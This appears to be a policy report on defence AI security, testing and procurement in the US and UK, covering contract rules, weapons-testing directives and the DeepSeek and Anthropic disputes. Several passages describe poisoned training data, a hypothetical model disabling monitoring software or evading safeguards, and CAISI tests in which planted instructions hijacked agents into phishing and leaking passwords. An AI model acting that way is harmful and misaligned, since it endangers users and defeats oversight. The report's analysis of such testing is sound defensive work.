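Section 1513 applies to a "covered entity", defined as one that has a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The protected technology includes the developer's weights and training data, but a developer without such an agreement is not a covered entity. The integrator would have a duty to protect the model from poisoning, even though the poisoning would have happened at another company before the integrator downloaded the model.

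The department could solve this by writing a flow-down into the new DFARS clause. The clause would need to apply to any supplier that trains the model or stores its weights for the product, because the existing trigger, handling protected information, would not work. The developer would have to keep records of its training data and restrict access to the weights. If the department left these terms out of DFARS, the integrator probably couldn't impose them, because of the limits on adding federal clauses to commercial subcontracts.

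As with the GSA drafts, a small integrator might not be able to make a large developer accept the clause, and an open model may come with no agreement to add it to. For open models, the department might accept checks the integrator can do itself, such as confirming that the downloaded file matches the developer's published digital fingerprint, scanning it for hidden code and testing how the model behaves. The fingerprint would show whether someone had altered the file after the developer published it, but not whether the training data was poisoned.

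Alternatively, the department could make its own agreement with the developer. The developer would then be a covered entity if the agreement included developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI. The department already deals directly with many of the largest companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. Direct agreements avoid the weak link between integrator and developer, but the department could hardly negotiate one with every company whose model ends up in a defence product.

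The Congressional Research Service reports that section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write security guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Developers outside the chain could still get this guidance. An integrator could ask its developer to follow it, and treat a refusal as a reason to choose another model.

### The Senate bill of October 2026

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, aimed at the largest AI suppliers. It would give the department 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent describes the main duties.

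A covered company would have to tell the department about its security practices, who has access to its model weights and training, and any unauthorized access or sabotage. It would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, it would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

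These duties would give the department information that assessments of the company's network and tests of the finished product do not provide. For example, if a developer found that its model had tried to disable monitoring software during an internal trial, the department could restrict the model's permissions before giving it access to military systems. But the seven-day limit, like the one in GSA's clause, gives companies an incentive to investigate slowly, because the seven days start only when the company concludes that the problem is material.

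The $100 million threshold protects small firms from the paperwork. The department's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers were each worth up to $200 million, so the threshold is clearly meant to cover companies of that size. A developer without a large contract could stay below the threshold even if several defence contractors built products on its model. The department might then know less about that model than about a rarely used one from a company with a bigger contract.

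Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill, S. 4656, which included limits on autonomous weapons. It had the same 72-hour and seven-day reporting periods, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June by Representative Jackson of Texas, called for guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting insider threats, but expressly made it voluntary. The amendment had no minimum contract value, so it could have helped small suppliers that the October bill would leave out.

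### The fiscal 2027 authorization text

The next annual defence act was still a bill in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8, based on the version it had reported on June 16 and the one the House had passed on July 22. The House released its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

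The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes, in section 234, a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI systems. These tools search an organisation's storage for sensitive data and flag any that too many people can access. For the truck repair assistant, one might find that the integrator had left a copy of the maintenance records in a folder open to all its staff. The pilot could help the department carry out section 1513, which already requires it to evaluate commercial products for continuously monitoring AI systems. The tools would be less useful against poisoning, since a forged manual may be in the right folder with the right permissions.

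Several other sections deal with military testing in general. Section 217 covers regional test hubs and a repository for test and evaluation, section 218 covers an alternative testing pathway for certain defence programmes, and section 212 covers the availability of operational testers' annual reports. A repository could save money if it let one programme reuse another's test cases for the same model. Public annual reports would help outsiders learn which systems had failed.

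Lawmakers had considered more direct AI measures earlier in the year. A subcommittee print from the House Armed Services Committee listed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The two would work well together, because a department that adopts models faster has less time to find their faults before deployment and needs to hear about them sooner afterwards.

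### Cost, false attestations and the security case

Small suppliers have good reason to worry about another layer of security rules. In its 2024 CMMC rule, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment and the annual affirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 if the company assessed itself. A firm that earns $150,000 a year from defence work would spend almost a quarter of that income on the outside assessment and affirmations.

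Those estimates leave out the cost of the security measures themselves, on the grounds that companies with CUI already had to have them. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses to comply, and reports that government research suggested Phase 2 would drive many businesses out of defence work. The larger figure may be a better guide to what these firms would have to spend. But if they still need to buy the measures, they have been handling CUI without the protection their contracts require, which strengthens the case for checking them.

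There were also too few assessors. Under the 2024 rule, more than 76,000 companies were expected to need an outside Level 2 assessment. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100 assessors, while experts said the department needed thousands. Each of those 100 would have to do about 250 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. An AI framework that depended on the same assessors would make the queue longer, and few of them are likely to know how to check training data for poisoning.

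Self-assessment is cheaper, but its record is poor. The department's inspector general issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent use of the required protections for CUI. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August that suggest the problem continues. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products or services and so benefit from such results, but the results are consistent with the earlier audits.

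A wrong self-assessment can also be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that signs its self-assessment without checking it can be liable, but one that makes an honest mistake is not. Employees who know about a false statement can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

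The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the score until June 2023, after investigators had subpoenaed it. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million. An outside assessment at the start would have cost far less. Suspending Phase 2 saves contractors money, but it also removes a check that could catch an error before a company official signs off on it.

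Many companies seem to want that check anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, had achieved Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued against loosening the standard during the pause. The department could keep outside assessments only for suppliers whose failure would do the most harm, which would also reduce the shortage of assessors.

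Section 1513 allows this approach. It directs the department to tailor the AI requirements to the work each company does and to weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development. A developer that stores the weights of a highly capable model can reasonably face strict controls and outside assessment. A firm with 12 employees that connects the model to maintenance records needs to protect the records and its copy of the model, but shouldn't have to build the kind of secure facility a frontier developer needs.

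The same division would make attestations safer to sign, because neither company would risk a False Claims Act case over facts that only the other knew. No integrator can truthfully promise that a developer's training data has not been poisoned, and even the developer may not know. But the integrator can state which version it installed, whether the file matched the developer's fingerprint and what its own tests found. The developer can state where it got its data and who could change the weights. An investigator could check each of these statements later.

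## How armed forces test AI before fielding it

An AI system that is protected from attackers may still fail in combat. Armed forces have long had their own methods for testing whether systems will work in combat, and the United States and Britain have both adapted them to AI. The US rules are most detailed for weapons and other specialised systems. The main US testing manual for AI leaves out language models, although the Department of Defense has given well over a million people access to them and wants to field new versions within 30 days of public release.

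### Developmental and operational testing

Suppose an army is buying software that finds tanks in drone video. If the contract requires the software to find 90% of tanks from three kilometres away, engineers can check this in developmental testing by parking a known number of tanks on a test range, flying the drone past and counting how many the software finds. The manufacturer usually takes part, because the aim is to find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

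In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the software on a realistic mission. Another unit plays the enemy, hiding its tanks under nets, setting out decoys and jamming the drone's signal. The testers check whether the soldiers find the tanks in time to act, which depends on the soldiers' training and their trust in the software as well as on the software. A product that met its 90% target on the range could still fail this test if it raised so many false alarms that the soldiers ignored it.

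In the United States, programme managers and contractors run most developmental tests, while each armed service has a separate agency for operational tests. Congress requires the Department of Defense to have an Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing of major weapons.

A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends developmental methods for autonomous systems, including adversarial testing, extensive simulation and "runtime assurance". In runtime assurance, a simpler program monitors the AI during use and takes over if the AI leaves safe limits. This can make a system safer even when nobody can test every situation it might meet, provided someone can define the limits in advance. That is easy for a maximum altitude but hard for errors such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

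### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, while a missile that a soldier fires at a chosen tank is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself. The directive covers both kinds, but not cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons.

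The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or get further instructions. The previous version used the word "ensure", and Scharre (2023) describes the new wording as softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon never fails. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and gives no number for those levels.

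Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against targets such as incoming missiles.

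The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The separate duty to test still applies, but the senior officials no longer check the results. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Even a yearly count of waivers would show whether they remained rare, without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

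An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An army approved to use its drone against tanks in a desert would probably need a new review to use it against trucks in a city. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that safety features work as well as before.

The 2023 directive appears to still be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The disagreement matters because the definition determines which weapons go to the three officials.

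A second set of rules covers AI in military systems, whether or not they are weapons. The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024) requires testers to keep a set of data that the developer never sees and that shares no examples with the training data. This set must cover both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Testers must evaluate the model inside the complete system and check whether users can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong. Tests of how well it survives an attack must include poisoned data and inputs meant to fool it.

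The manual also directs testers to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's training data, model and training methods. A company that builds a model for the army can agree to this at the start, but an integrator that licenses a commercial model usually can't, because it has never had that access.

The director of operational testing approves the test plans for major programmes and any others on the office's oversight list. Each programme must write its own criteria for further tests after fielding and watch for data drift, when the data a system receives no longer resembles the data it was trained on. The manual sets no common pass mark, so a system of modest ability could pass if its programme's requirements were low.

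The manual does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. The exclusion is understandable, because counting the tanks a system misses is much easier than grading a ten-page logistics plan. But for now the department has no standard operational test for generative AI, the kind most of its staff use.

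### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is Britain's single policy for all military AI, from weapons to personnel software. It expressly covers language models used in human resources, but leaves out common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from their output is low. It would therefore require testing for a chatbot that plans ammunition deliveries but not for one that tidies up emails.

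The policy depends on defining the conditions in which a system should work, which it calls the "operational design domain". For the tank-finding software, these might be daylight, light rain and flights below 2,000 metres. The project must show that the software performs acceptably throughout that domain, including at its edges, and behaves safely outside it. In fog, for instance, it could warn the operator that its results are unreliable. A separate team must verify the model on data kept apart from the training data.

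JSP 936 requires more confidence where failure would do more harm, but it doesn't set a universal error rate either. When AI replaces people or older technology, the project team can argue that the AI is at least as safe as what it replaces. An agency that compares a benefits tool with its human examiners uses the same reasoning.

Approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after the project has taken precautions.

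| Remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry responsible for the project, such as the Army |

AI that contributes to the use of physical force must go to the ministry's AI policy unit. This system is more flexible than the American one, because a dangerous logistics tool can reach ministers even though it isn't a weapon. But it relies on project teams to rate their own risk honestly, and a team in a hurry has an incentive to choose "moderate".

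If a project retrains a model, it must test both the new behaviour and the old, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. The project must also show that the AI still performs well after a substantial change to the system that runs it, such as a new processor or operating system. If the project moves the AI to another vehicle or aircraft, it must analyse the differences. If the AI starts to cause severe harm, the ministry must stop using the AI until the ministry can manage the risk.

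JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, who pass its requirements to suppliers through contracts. A supplier that builds on another company's software must give "compelling arguments" that this doesn't undermine confidence in the product. If the supplier's evidence isn't sufficient, the ministry may have to do extra testing itself.

The cover note describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of the officials responsible for implementing it. A June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by PulseAugur, examines the practical difficulties of applying it. *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a military ethics tool, noted that the second part of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, was not publicly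 available. The policy calls for a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

### Why rare failures are expensive to test for

Neither country's rules specify how many trials are enough, but testers can calculate a minimum. Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of its uses and each trial is independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the weapon fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials in a row (0.99²⁹⁹). So after 299 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

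After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound *p* on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *p* is small. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

The table shows what this would mean for a test range that can run ten trials a day at $20,000 each. The capacity and price are invented.

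| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Days of testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | 299 | 30 | $6 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 | $60 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,996 (about eight years) | $599 million |

Even a weapon that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If it fails once, testers need about 473 trials in total to show that its failure rate is below 1%.

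The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 280 of 300 clean trials took place in good weather and 20 in snow, the failure rate in snow could still be as high as 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 trials in snow. An army that wanted the same assurance for every combination of five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain would need about 6,000 trials.

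Trials must be independent too. Three hundred frames from one video of a tank are much closer to one trial than to 300. An enemy also won't choose conditions at random. If it learns that a camouflage pattern fools the software, it will paint that pattern on every tank, and a failure that was rare in testing will become common in battle.

Simulation can provide thousands of trials cheaply, but it can't show what happens in conditions that its designers left out or got wrong. Testers can use simulations to search for likely failures, then use live trials to test the most worrying ones. This finds faults better than choosing conditions at random, but testers can no longer apply the 3/*n* rule to the results.

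### Test figures for Project Maven

The US military's Maven system is one of the few military AI systems with public accuracy figures. It uses computer vision to pick out possible targets in drone and satellite images, and people decide whether to act on them. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

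Testers don't need 300 trials to find a weakness that large. Testing on ten tanks in the snow would almost certainly have revealed it, while testing on thousands in the desert might never have done so. The figures came from the military and covered only one kind of target, and the models have changed since. Even so, the figures show how badly a single average can mislead a commander who is about to fight in winter.

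Maven was useful despite its errors because it was fast. An operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without. That leaves 45 seconds for each target. Soldiers recognize targets in images more accurately than Maven, so an operator who uses that time to check the image properly makes up for its mistakes. If the operator doesn't, the army makes errors faster too. Operational testing should therefore measure how often people catch the system's mistakes at the pace they will work in combat.

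### The 30-day aim and the smaller test office

The Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025, published a new AI strategy in January. In a memorandum dated January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, which the department must treat as a "primary procurement criterion". By contrast, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

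Hegseth listed testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to faster fielding. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. It cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, which Congress requires by law, but Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual are largely the department's own policy. The memorandum orders officials to measure how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. It also calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity", but doesn't specifically require them to measure error rates.

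The office that oversees operational testing had already lost about half its staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an order Hegseth signed on May 27, 2025, said the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery. The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

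GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office also shortened its oversight list in 2025, for several reasons. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of classified programmes and of those on a faster purchasing route. Without such a requirement, the office might not oversee AI projects on that route, although the services would still have to test them.

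### How chatbots reached GenAI.mil

The department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. By July 2026, the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A dispute over contract terms kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

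ChatGPT arrived almost nine months after officials said it would soon join the platform, and about two months after the date OpenAI had given in June. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) attributed the launch to "months of security testing". This suggests that the 30-day aim hasn't eliminated security checks. It doesn't prove that 30 days is unrealistic, since approving a new supplier takes longer than updating an approved one.

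Vincent reported that the department's announcements indicated all three products had cleared Impact Level 5, a security standard for services that hold sensitive unclassified data. Like FedRAMP certification, Impact Level 5 covers security rather than accuracy, and the department does not appear to have published error rates for any of the three on military work. The assessment framework that Congress ordered in section 1533 could require tests of accuracy on military work, but it isn't due until June 2027.

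The initial uses of ChatGPT are mostly modest, such as filling out travel forms and helping with policy documents. An employee can usually spot and correct a mistake in a travel form. The January strategy is more ambitious and includes a project to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Reliability with travel forms is not enough evidence that a model is fit for that work.

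### Testing in use or testing first

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay is dangerous too. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy*. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, staff use the worse model for every month that testing takes. Users also try things no tester would think of. If 1.7 million people each asked one question a day, a fault that affects one question in 100,000 would appear about 17 times a day.

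But a fault that appears 17 times a day is useful to testers only if users recognise and report it. They will notice when a chatbot refuses to open a file, but may miss a reference to a repealed regulation. Testing in use also exposes people to the failures it is meant to find. That may be acceptable for a travel form, but not for a weapon that could kill civilians or the soldiers using it.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues for independent testing before fielding. Its fact sheet, which Senator Warren's office (2026) cited in an August letter about GAO's review, argued that the cuts to the test office put troops at risk. A programme manager who has promised a delivery date, or a company waiting for payment, has reasons to see a poor result as minor, while an independent tester has less to lose by reporting it. The Maven figures also support testing before fielding,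 since an army would much rather discover the system's problem with snow during testing than in a winter battle.

For language models, the two approaches conflict less than the department's complaints about "blockers" suggest. Live weapons trials are slow because each one needs a range, a crew and often a target, but a language model can answer 3,000 questions in a few hours. Writing good questions and deciding what counts as a correct answer is the slow part, and the department could do most of that before the next model comes out. It could keep the questions secret, as the 2024 manual requires for other AI, and run them on every new version. It could then hold back a model that did worse than its predecessor on supply regulations, and still get a better one to users well within 30 days.

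Such a test would cover office work, where a person has time to check the answer. For a system that helps choose targets, the department would still need trials with soldiers, realistic opponents and bad weather. Ten trials a day for 30 days would be just enough to show a failure rate below 1% in one set of conditions, and only if no trial failed.

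## Barring a supplier: DeepSeek and Anthropic

A government can also keep a supplier's models out of its systems, however well they do in tests. The United States did this twice within three months. In December 2025 Congress barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from defence work, less than three months after CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published an unfavourable evaluation of its models. In March 2026 the Department of Defense designated the American developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the two failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude.

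### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, summarises tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some private. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore apply to a contractor that runs the model on its own servers, but they can't show what happens to data sent to DeepSeek.

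The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

The security results matter more to an agency that wants to use an AI agent. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions for them to find. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened, since it could mean 12% of the time against 1%, or 60% against 5%. An agency would need the actual rates to decide whether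 even the American models were safe enough to read its email.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In the censorship tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's models out of a payments office's inbox, but they don't support every conclusion officials drew. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of three models from one Chinese company can't show whether the same is true of French or Canadian models.

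### Section 1532 of the defence act

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act gave the department 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, and any successor to that AI. It also covers AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%, directly or indirectly. For example, if High Flyer owned half of a fund that owned 40% of a startup, its indirect stake would be 20%, and the startup's AI would be barred.

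A weaker rule covers a wider group, including companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and companies on certain government lists. The defence secretary had to "consider" guidance excluding AI from this group, but must first determine that the AI poses a risk to national security. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1532 as prohibiting systems from these countries, but the text makes only the ban on DeepSeek and High Flyer automatic. The same act calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

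Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. This appears to bar a consultant from using DeepSeek to draft a report for the department, even though the department never receives the model. The consultant can still use DeepSeek in work for a supermarket chain.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, testing and other analysis needed for national security, operational military activities such as counterterrorism, or "mission critical functions". The secretary must also take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risk. The exception for "mission critical functions" is broad enough to cover almost anything the department badly wants, but the testing exception is valuable because it lets the department keep studying a model that its adversaries may use.

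The ban depends on who made the model. Section 1532 doesn't mention CAISI's evaluation, set a score that would lift the ban or give an expiry date. DeepSeek could fix every weakness CAISI found and still be barred, while a model from another Chinese company could do worse and remain legal until the secretary acted.

Later tests show how quickly the evidence can change. In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, calling it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and estimating that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which used unpublished questions, it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored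 78%.

V4 cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The price disadvantage DeepSeek had in September 2025 had mostly disappeared, at least against that model. The published evaluation of V4 includes no results for hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship, so readers can't tell from it whether DeepSeek had corrected the most serious problems from the first round.

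CAISI tested for hijacking again when it evaluated GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and situation, it used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on separate practice data, much as a real attacker would rehearse. Z.ai had published no agent security results, so a contractor relying on the developer's figures would have learned nothing about this risk.

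### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By 2025, after 18 months of vetting, Anthropic had a clearance to support top-secret work. It also had a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

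Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, in the same memorandum that set the 30-day aim for new models.

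Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Better test results could resolve the objection about weapons, but not the main objection about surveillance, since a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier.

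The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier deciding the matter. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably worry about that, because even a restriction on something the department has no plans to do can cause trouble if the two sides disagree during an operation about what counts as autonomous.

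### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the department would have no reason to compel the supply of a model it considered too dangerous to use. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

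The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as Defense would have six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military into obeying its terms of service. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Defense Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

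Agencies acted quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the State Department told staff to remove the company as a subcontractor. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on March 2, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited Anthropic's contract demands and its statements to the press. Yet on March 4 he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

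The department used two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that control weapons, to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power, but its wording is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which disagreed.

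### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the case continued. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused section 3252. She read that section as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

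The evidence about testing counted heavily against the department. Its staff and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before approving it. They give the model prompts that resemble its intended uses and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Once a model is in place, the company can't see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The government did not contest this evidence but argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. However, the department decides when to install a new version and can test it first. The district court noted that the department never explained in its record why such tests would be insufficient.

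In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the act.

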